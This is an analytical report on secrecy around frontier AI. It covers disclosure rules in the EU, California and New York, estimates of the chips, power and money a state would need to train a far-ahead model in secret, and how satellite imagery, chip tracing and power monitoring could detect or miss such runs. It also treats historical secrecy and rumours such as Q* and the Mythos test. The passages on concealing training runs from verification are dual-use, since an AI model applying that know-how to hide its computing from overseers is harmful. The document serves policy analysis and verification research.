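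The public cannot get these reports through California's public-records law. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the office will publish yearly summaries that combine incidents and leave out names. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved. Readers might learn of three incidents, for example, but not that all involved the same unreleased model.

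New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. Officials therefore know which companies to ask about internal models, but the companies do not have to list those models. California does more to protect employees who report dangers, which matters because an employee may be the only person willing to tell officials about an undisclosed model.

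### One model in three versions

Suppose a large Californian company has signed the European code and builds a model that completes 80% of a difficult hacking test when its safeguards are off. It sells the model in Europe with safeguards. It then trains a copy on military data for a European defence ministry, which raises the score to 90%. It also keeps an improved version, which scores 95%, for its own researchers.

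The company produces the most paperwork when it sells the public version in Europe. The 80% score belongs in the technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and in the detailed safety report that the code's signatories prepare when they sell a model. The code defines a model to include its most advanced versions with few or no safeguards, so the company shouldn't report only the lower score that ordinary users would get. Businesses that build products on the model receive a description of its abilities and limits, but might not get the hacking score. The public can read the California report, but the company may have described the result in general terms or removed the number.

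The ministry's version is mostly exempt from the EU Act if the ministry uses it only for defence. The AI Office can still read about the model it came from. That information would suggest that the ministry's version is good at hacking, but not that it reaches 90%. The law would be less clear if the company had built a model only for the ministry and never sold it to anyone else. Article 2(3) does not mention models, so the company might still have to give the AI Office documents, but the ministry could argue that the EU has no authority over its national security.

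California could still require a public report on the ministry's version, because the ministry is a third party. This depends on whether the extra training counts as a substantial modification, which the company helps decide by setting its own criteria. If the company publishes a report, it can remove the 90% figure on national-security grounds but must say that it removed something.

The internal version has the highest score and the fewest public documents. If staff use it only in California, the EU Act may not apply. If they use it in a European office, the AI Office would probably see the company's general safety policy and any reports of serious incidents, but not a detailed report on the model. California gets a summary of the assessed risks, which need not include the 95%.

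| Version | What the EU's AI Office may see | What California's officials may see | What anyone may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold publicly, 80% | Full test results and safety report | The public report | Summary of training content, California report with possible removals |
| Defence ministry, 90% | Documents on the original model | A public report, if the changes are substantial | The same report, with possible removals |
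| Internal, 95% | Safety policy and incident reports, if the Act applies | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports | Safety policy and combined yearly incident summaries |

The defence exemption explains only part of this secrecy. If Europe abolished it, the AI Office might learn about the 90% score, but confidentiality rules would still keep it from the public. People outside the company might still not learn about the 95% score, because European and Californian law both require their most detailed reports only when a company supplies a model to someone else.

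### Documented cases

There is no public case in which Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe treaty or the exemption from US agency lists has clearly kept a model's ability secret. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, since an exemption that kept an ability secret might leave no trace. But these exemptions apply to systems and activities, and even without them, the laws would rarely have required anyone to publish a model's test scores.

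The government has certainly withheld some information about AI abilities, because the hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified. An outsider's request for the threshold would presumably be refused under the first exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The National Cyber Director's office withheld documents from the Protect Democracy Project, but those documents concern the testing framework, so the refusal does not show that the office is hiding a particular model's result.

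Company confidentiality has hidden some of the best evidence, including material that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. Anthropic did not need a national-security exemption to remove it. If Anthropic sent California a summary about Model 2 in the month before it described the model publicly, the state's confidentiality rules made little difference to what the public learned. But a company that never described its internal models publicly could keep them out of view for much longer, and the only official record would be in a file at the Office of Emergency Services.

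## Whether a state could hold a far better system in secret

Exemptions and confidentiality rules can keep documents from the public, but a government that secretly had a much better AI system than any company would also have to hide the computers that trained it. "Much better" here means at least a year or two ahead in most subjects. The claim that a government has such a system is far stronger than the claim that officials see a company's model a few weeks early.

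In *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that no government could hide the computing power needed, hire the talent or spend a trillion dollars without anyone noticing. But a single training run costs far less than a trillion dollars, so the argument needs a more careful cost estimate.

### Chips, power and money

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Suppose a state wanted to do a run of that size in 90 days, with chips that each deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip.

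- Speed needed: 5 × 10^26 operations / 7.8 million seconds = 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second
- Chips needed: 6.4 × 10^19 / (4 × 10^14) = about 160,000
- Power needed: 160,000 × 1.4 kW = about 225 MW

The 1.4 kW figure covers each chip and its share of the servers and network. For 100,000 H100s, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates 130 MW, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates 150 MW.

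Google has a data centre of about this size in Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, uses 237 MW and cost $9 billion. At the same price per unit of computing, the state's version would cost about $7 billion. Congress gave US civilian and military intelligence about $106 billion for fiscal 2024, so the agencies could afford such a data centre, but it would take almost 7% of a year's budget.

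The US government's best-known supercomputers are smaller. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for classified nuclear-weapons work, has about 44,500 chips roughly comparable to H100s. At the speed assumed above, the run would take it almost eleven months. Its owners publicise the machine, although much of its work is secret. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 newer Nvidia chips.

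A state that repeated Grok 4's training run would only match a model from mid-2025. Epoch AI says the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If that trend continued, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about ten times as many operations as Grok 4's, or the work of 1.6 million H100s for 90 days. Newer chips use less power for the same work, and at the efficiency of Google Omaha's newest building, the state would need about 1,100 MW. That is slightly more than the roughly 1,037 MW at the biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The state could use a smaller site if it trained for longer.

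A state would need a very large project to get well ahead. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, concluded that the United States could get about two years ahead of the existing trend by the end of 2027 if it spent at the peak rate of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion a year, and merged most private AI computing into one project. The project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and use 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand. Berg and Ho did not assume that the project would be secret, and it is hard to see how it could be, since it would cost more than twice the US intelligence budget each year and the companies would know that their computers had been taken.

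Besides money and chips, the state would also need engineers who had managed very large training runs, and most of them work for the companies it would be trying to beat. These runs are interrupted often. Teague and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 160,000 would have one about every 19 minutes. The state would have secret data that the companies lack, but not millions of customers whose requests show where a model fails.

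### Traces of a large run

Chip sales give a rough indication of how large a secret cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think outsiders could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million with no known owner. That million could include a cluster of 160,000 chips, but probably not one large enough to match the frontier of December 2026. A cluster of 27 million would exceed the world total. These comparisons are rough because one new chip can do the work of several H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified programmes have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

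The data centre would be hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. They can also work out when the land was cleared and the roofs were finished. Construction can take thousands of workers, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 in July 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. The four it missed were all below that size. The 225 MW site in the example is more than twenty times larger.

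These methods work less well when a state is trying to hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The sites in Epoch AI's public catalogue held only 15% of the world's frontier chips, so a data centre's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

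A state could also use a data centre that everyone knows about. Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted by 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Outside measurements may not reveal what the computers are doing either. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites an experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, but says this is harder to do from a whole facility's meter. The state would then depend on people to keep the secret. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing, so some of their staff would know about a very large rental.

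### What the NSA's behaviour suggests

If the US government had a much better system, it would have less need for commercial ones. Yet the NSA used Claude Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. Defense One reported that parts of the agency then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June export controls. That loss would have mattered little to an agency with a far better model of its own.

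Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no agency has publicly confirmed this. If it is true, the government probably did not already have an AI that was better at finding weaknesses, because it would have used that AI to find and repair the ones Mythos exploited.

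A secret programme might be so closely guarded that most of the NSA doesn't know about it. This could explain the agency's behaviour, but the state would gain much less of an advantage from a system that its own hackers and analysts couldn't use.

### Cheaper ways to get ahead

Instead of training a model from scratch, a state could have a company's model trained further on classified data, as the Pentagon has planned. If this took 1% of the operations in the worked example, about 1,600 chips could do it in 90 days on just over 2 MW, which would be easy to overlook. The resulting model might be years ahead of any commercial one on a few secret subjects, because the companies don't have the data. It might also be several months ahead at hacking, where agencies have their own records but the companies are also working hard. But the company might release a stronger general model before the agency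 had finished.

Secret tools would give a smaller lead. Fortune describes secure systems, built by contractors, in which software fetches passages from a protected library and an unmodified commercial model processes them. Better tools can raise a model's performance considerably, but AI companies build tools too, so a lead of more than a few months would be surprising.

A government could also steal a company's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. AI Frontiers notes that to reach the frontier, a thief would have to take an internal model soon after training. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, with level 5 meant to stop the world's best attackers. Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with level 2. Theft by a capable state is therefore plausible, but it would give the state only the same lead over the public that the company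 has, perhaps two months. That lead would shrink unless the state could improve the model on its own or steal the next one.

A secret discovery about how to train models could give the largest lead. If the discovery makes training *f* times more efficient, and the computing available for frontier models grows by a factor *g* each year, the discovery is worth roughly

lead in years = ln *f* / ln *g*

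A tenfold gain gives a lead of about 17 months if *g* is 5. Companies also find more efficient methods every year. If these triple *g* to 15, the lead falls to about 10 months.

The discovery would also make the plant easier to hide. With a tenfold gain, El Capitan could match Grok 4's training run in about a month and the estimated frontier run of December 2026 in about eleven months. This is the best case for the strong claim, because the government already has the machine. But researchers usually have to test a new method at large scale before they can rely on it. The companies have more chips for such tests and probably more people looking for the same method.

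| Route | What the state would need | Plausible lead over the companies |
|---|---|---|
| National training project | About $244 billion a year, 7.4 GW, most private AI computing | About 2 years, but very visible |
| Further training on classified data | A company's model, perhaps 2 MW | Years on a few secret subjects, months at hacking, none in general |
| Secret tools | A company's model, good programmers | Up to a few months on suitable tasks |
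| Stolen weights | Access to an internal model | None over the model's owner |
| Tenfold gain in efficiency | A major discovery, a plant one-tenth the size | About 10 to 17 months, until a company finds it too |

The leads in the table are rough estimates. A state could also combine routes, for example by training a company's newest model on classified data and giving it secret tools. This is the most plausible kind of secret system. It could be dangerous in espionage or cyberattacks, but its general intelligence would still come from the company's model.

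### China

A secret Chinese system would have to overtake the American companies' systems. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best public model was about eight months behind the best public American ones in May 2026. If undisclosed models are two months ahead of the public ones, it was about ten months behind the best in existence. Other measures suggest a smaller gap. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

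China has enough electricity. Epoch AI's upper estimate for US AI data centres in late 2027, 30 gigawatts, would be about 2.5% of China's generating capacity, compared with 5% of America's. Chips are the bigger problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW. The site would need about six months for the run in the worked example. It uses about 2.1 kW for each H100's worth of computing, so a site that could finish in 90 days would need about 340 MW, which would make it more conspicuous than an American one.

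The Chinese state could order its companies to pool their chips. According to the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, China has 1.12 million chips. If each were as good as an H100, together they could complete a December 2026 frontier training run in about four months. But the companies would have to stop most of their other AI work, and their customers would notice.

Smuggled chips make the total less certain. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates smuggled computing at between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips. Even the lower figure exceeds the 160,000 chips in the worked example, so China may well have enough unrecorded computing to train a strong model in secret. However, smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers, and someone would have to gather them at one site or a few well-connected ones. China might therefore have a secret model better than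 its public ones, but a large lead over the American companies would also require a major discovery.

### What governments have kept secret before

Governments have kept important ideas in mathematics secret for years. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, six years after Ellis had it, and three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977, four years after he did. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, 27 years after Ellis's discovery.

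IBM and the NSA kept a lead for longer. IBM staff learned of differential cryptanalysis while designing the Data Encryption Standard, a code that the US government adopted in 1977. An attacker using this technique encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences carry through to the coded versions. IBM knew of it by 1974 and kept it secret for 18 years for national-security reasons, according to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. The NSA had asked for the secrecy, according to an encyclopedia entry hosted by SolarSPELL. Biham and Shamir discovered the technique independently and published it in 1990, so the lead lasted about 16 years.

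Outsiders could see that parts of the standard resisted the attack much better than random choices would have, which suggested that the designers had known about it. Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had strengthened the standard so well that the attack would require more than 10^15 bytes of chosen messages.

These cases show that a company and an intelligence agency can share a secret idea for a long time, and they could do the same with a training method for AI. But cryptography in the 1970s was a small field in which the NSA had the most resources and its pick of the experts, while AI is now a huge commercial field whose researchers often move between rival companies. Cocks also needed almost no equipment to develop his method, whereas AI researchers need many chips to test whether a promising idea works in a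 frontier model.

The atomic bomb is a better comparison for a large plant. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how, in 1943, Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, did not appear on any maps, and families arrived there under code names. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. A government could therefore hide a huge industrial project from the public, at least during a war and before satellites.

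The United States failed to hide its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. Flerov could infer from the missing articles that a project existed, but not how to make a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies.

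Flerov's method of looking for researchers who have stopped publishing would work less well for AI. The leading companies already keep many of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher who stops publishing may have joined one of them. It would be more suspicious if many well-known researchers left the companies at about the same time and nobody could say where they had gone.

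## Speculation about secret systems and its effect on debate

People regularly claim that a government has a secret AI system far ahead of the companies' models, though such a system would be hard to hide. Others claim that a company has privately reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or that officials know something alarming that would explain their policies.

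### Where the claims come from

The belief that governments are years ahead often rests on stories about older technology. In *Anthropic, Hegseth, and the Strange Politics of Control*, the blogger The AI Philosopher recalls a veteran who said the US military already had high-definition video in the 1980s. Several military officers also told the blogger that public technology is years behind what the top of the defence establishment has. The veteran may well have been right, but the Japanese broadcaster NHK was demonstrating high-definition television in public by 1981. The military's equipment could have been too expensive for households without the technology being secret.

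AI also differs from many military technologies in that it did not grow out of defence funding, a point Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)* attributes to Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. The article takes its name from a podcast interview in which Buchanan said AGI might be only a few years away. The host, Ezra Klein, had been hearing the same forecast from people at AI companies, so it was not secret knowledge, although the title suggests it was. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of the interview on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the government "hasn't a clue", because officials who really expected AGI would have taken decisive action.

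Officials know things the public doesn't, including classified test results, but their main policies in 2026 have adequate public explanations. The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist who said the White House turned towards oversight because Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were writing rules, and David Sacks had lost his post as AI czar. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared AI-led attacks on banks. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) explains that even the official switch to "super intelligence" came about because Trump thinks the word "artificial" sounds fake and gives the technology a branding problem.

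Government officials have also not behaved like a group that shares one secret. Bessent and the White House chief of staff were surprised in May when Sacks talked Trump out of signing the first executive order. In April, Axios reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, lacked access to Mythos while more than 40 companies and other organisations had it. *‘It’s going to be fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a senior industry source as saying it was "not clear the president understands the technology".

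### From Q* to o1

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the letter was a key development before the dismissal. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, identifies the secret project as Q*. Q* could reportedly solve mathematics problems at a schoolchild's level, which excited researchers because language models were then poor at reasoning. A person who spoke to The Verge denied that the board had received such a letter.

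Later evidence has weakened the claim about the dismissal. The board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). In a 2026 lawsuit, board members and executives testified about his alleged dishonesty and resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who helped remove him, said he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). A case that took months to assemble probably didn't depend on a last-minute discovery, although worries about Q* may have added to the board's distrust.

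The claim about the technology was partly right. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI renamed Q* "Strawberry", and *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) identifies Strawberry as the model OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 answered 74% of questions correctly, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Digital Trends gives 83%, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, but the 83% comes from taking the most common answer in 64 attempts. OpenAI had therefore found an important method, and anyone who took the rumour as a hint that models would soon reason much better was right. But o1 was not AGI, and people used it for a long time without any threat to humanity.

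A similar rumour in January 2025 had less substance. Axios had reported, without naming its sources, that a leading company would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". According to BGR, Axios also reported that Altman would brief officials privately on 30 January and that OpenAI staff were "jazzed and spooked". Fortune (2025) detected "more than a whiff of hype". Posts claiming that OpenAI had already built AGI went viral, and Altman replied, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Fortune (2025)). The day before, one of OpenAI's reasoning researchers had complained about "vague AI hype", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). Within two weeks OpenAI released a research assistant and Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator completed 38% of the tasks on a test of computer use, compared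 with about 72% for people.

### The Mythos "breach"

The first rumours about Claude Mythos were accurate because they came from Anthropic's own files. The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model* reports that a configuration error in March 2026 exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished items, including drafts that described the model as far better than Opus 4.6 at programming and academic reasoning. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed.

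A later story about Mythos became less accurate as it spread. It began on 11 June, when Senator Warner, arguing at a hearing for mandatory tests before release, said the model had broken into almost all classified systems within hours. The Economist quoted him, and social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains. By 21 June the story had reached Russia, where Lenta.ru ran the headline *Нейросеть взломала засекреченные данные Агентства национальной безопасности США* (2026), which means "Neural network hacked classified data of the US National Security Agency".

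Shashank Joshi of The Economist said it would be a mistake to read Warner literally and regretted leaving out caveats. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* describes the test as an authorised drill on the government's own networks. An unnamed US official gave a more modest account on 23 June in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together and that Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

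Warner's account and the official's differ on whether Mythos gained access, and outsiders can't tell which is right. Neither account describes an attack by an outsider. Even the more modest account counts against the idea that the government already had something better.

### How much silence proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a government secretly has a far better system. Journalists look for it and find nothing. If the system exists, there was a 90% chance that they would find nothing, and if it doesn't, they were certain to find nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

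P(system | silence) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1.0) = 0.045 / 0.995 ≈ 4.5%

The search has barely changed the estimate. The result depends heavily on how hard the system would be to hide.

| Chance that a real system would leave no visible trace | Belief after silence, starting at 5% | Belief after silence, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.95% | 49.7% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 33.3% |
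| 10% | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

A company's model with some extra training on classified data belongs near the top of the table, and a national training project belongs near the bottom. Silence should therefore almost convince even someone who strongly believed in a national project that none exists, but it is very weak evidence against the smaller system.

More searches help only if they are independent. If ten independent searches each had a 90% chance of missing the system and all found nothing, the estimated probability that it exists would fall from 5% to 1.8%. But if ten journalists check the same satellite images, they will probably all miss the same site.

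Rumours are weak evidence too, because they spread whether or not they are true. Suppose a rumour has an 80% chance of appearing if a secret system exists and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Hearing the rumour should then raise a 5% estimate that the system exists to only 6.6%. A denial is even weaker evidence if officials would issue it either way.

Some people treat the lack of evidence for secret AI systems as a sign of a good cover-up. This is usually a mistake, since a system that doesn't exist is even less likely to leave traces than a well-hidden one. The exception is an unexpected silence, such as the missing physics articles that alerted Flerov in 1942.

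### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, secrecy led many Americans to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

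President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes had not shown large deployments. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he didn't want to reveal the flights to win an argument. Satellites began to return photographs in August 1960. In September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The Soviets probably had about four operational missiles, fewer than the United States had.

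The Soviet Union hid how few missiles it had, and the United States kept secret the evidence that might have calmed its own public. The US Air Force and missile manufacturers also benefited from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. However, the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after officials knew these estimates were wrong, so the error can't explain the whole build-up.

A supposed secret Chinese lead in AI could have a similar effect. The Los Angeles Times reports that American AI companies have argued that regulation would hinder them in a race with China. This gives them a reason to make China sound close. Agencies with better information may be unable to publish it. Satellite photographs could eventually settle how many missile launchers there were, but they would be much less useful for finding a well-trained model on an ordinary server.

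### Effects on the debate about risk

Speculation can make people more afraid than the evidence justifies. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow that definite, dramatic claims spread because they provoke emotion, and that clarifications rarely spread as far. In the Mythos case, people argued over whether someone had hacked the NSA instead of whether Warner was right about mandatory tests.

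Speculation can also strengthen the case for a race. PJ Media's *The Government Claims That Anthropic's 'Mythos' Is a 'Generational Leap'* (2026) presented the restricted release of Mythos as a sign of "a genuine arms race" in which national survival might be at stake. The concern was reasonable, since other countries will probably build similar models, but the restriction was not evidence that any of them was close to doing so. If two governments each believe that the other has a secret lead, both have a reason to cut back on testing, even if neither is ahead.

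People who think the real system is hidden may stop paying attention to published evidence. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders wrote to the government in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to AP. Someone who believed the breach story could dismiss the signatories as people who hadn't seen the secret results. If they later learned that the story was false, they might make the opposite mistake and dismiss UK AISI's measurements as more hype.

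The number of people who share such stories is a poor guide to how many believe them. In a 2021 study of political headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people were often willing to share headlines they would judge false if asked. A survey about secret AI would need to distinguish the belief that companies have better models than the public can use, which is true, from the belief that a government has a superintelligence.

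### When speculation is useful

Some secret leads have been real, including the NSA's in cryptography. Experts can also be too confident that a rival is behind. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought the most likely date for that first bomb was mid-1953.

Rumours also sometimes prompt people to disclose facts. The official might never have described the Mythos test to a reporter if Warner had not made his remark. The Q* report was also useful because it named a company and a skill, so outsiders could compare its claims with what OpenAI later released. They can't do the same with the claim that the military is "years ahead" in some unspecified way.

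Planning for an unlikely secret system can be sensible too. At a probability of 4.5%, a precaution that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm would be more than about 22 times as costly as the precaution. The case is stronger for measures that would be useful anyway, such as repairing software and protecting model weights from theft, since public models and ordinary spies already threaten both. It is much weaker for a crash programme to match a rival's imagined system, because the programme could prompt the rival to start building a real one.

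## Whether outsiders do misjudge the frontier

People can misjudge AI badly without believing that a government has a secret system. To blame secrecy for a mistake, one has to show that the person would have avoided it with access to the hidden information. Forecasts are useful for checking how well people judge AI, because forecasters give a number before anyone knows the answer.

### Forecasters and experts

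The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so carelessness probably doesn't explain their mistakes.

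In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed on 20 December.

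The test had only 15 problems. The experts expected the best model to solve about two of them in 2026, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to an unsigned note under the institute's post, earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than they had together.

Secrecy may have contributed to this error. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 by 11 December, so its staff probably already had the model when the survey opened on 20 November. Nobody who had seen its score would have predicted 14%. But the question covered the whole of 2026, and everyone knew that companies would release new models in that time. A delay of a few weeks also can't explain why the experts thought 33% would take until 2030.

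The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives another example, using METR's time horizon at the stricter 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026. The median expert predicted a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

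The experts seem to have relied on an old trend. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months implies a doubling roughly every seven months, the rate METR published in 2025. At the 4.2-month doubling time UK AISI estimated in May 2026, the horizon would have reached about six hours by the end of the year.

Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview well before the survey began, so a model with a three-hour horizon already existed. The forecasters did not have METR's figure, but they had good reason to expect a high one, because Anthropic had published other impressive scores for the model on 7 April.

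Access to private information did not clearly help, either. The median expert predicted that a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Some of the experts lead AI companies and may have seen unreleased models, but few superforecasters are likely to have seen any. If hidden results were the main thing forecasters lacked, the experts would probably have predicted faster progress. A few well-informed experts might not shift the median, though, and it is too early to say which group is right.

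Older forecasts were also too low. In a tournament that began in 2022, experts gave probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the accuracy that models had reached on three language and mathematics tests by June 2025. Events with those probabilities happen fairly often, so these errors are milder than the one about programming. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI had crossed a threshold relevant to biological risk in early 2025, although most of the biosecurity experts it surveyed had not expected this before 2030. Limited access may have mattered more in that case, because safeguards often stop ordinary users from seeing what a model knows about dangerous biology.

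### What the public believes

Polls on AI usually measure people's hopes and fears, which are poor evidence of what they think AI can do. CBS News found that most Americans expect AI to take away jobs and that nearly two-thirds doubt government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately. Someone could give both answers while greatly underrating or overrating current models.

The institute's survey comes closer to an answer. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was only slightly below the experts', but its median date for AI to manage eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than theirs. The public therefore expects slower progress, though this doesn't show what people think models can do now. A pollster could test that by asking people to guess a score that testers have already published. If most people guessed far too low, secrecy could not explain their error.

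### What Congress can learn in secret

Members of Congress can receive classified information because of their office, without a background check, although House members must first take an oath of secrecy. In practice, the executive branch decides whom to brief. It can invite all senators, only the relevant committees, or, for the most sensitive matters, a few leaders. Aides need a clearance, and many don't have one.

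Suppose officials in a secure room tell a senator which models have passed the NSA's hacking threshold. She has to leave her notes behind, and she can't tell the uncleared aide who is drafting her AI bill. The aide therefore relies on public sources, which may suggest that those models are harmless.

The senator can't tell voters either. The Constitution protects her from prosecution for what she says in the Senate or in a committee, but the Senate can still punish her. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected the reading but not his arrangement to have a private publisher print the papers. Most members avoid the risk by speaking vaguely, so the public may hear that a briefing was alarming but not what was in it. Vague remarks can lead people to overrate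 a model, as happened after Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and classified systems.

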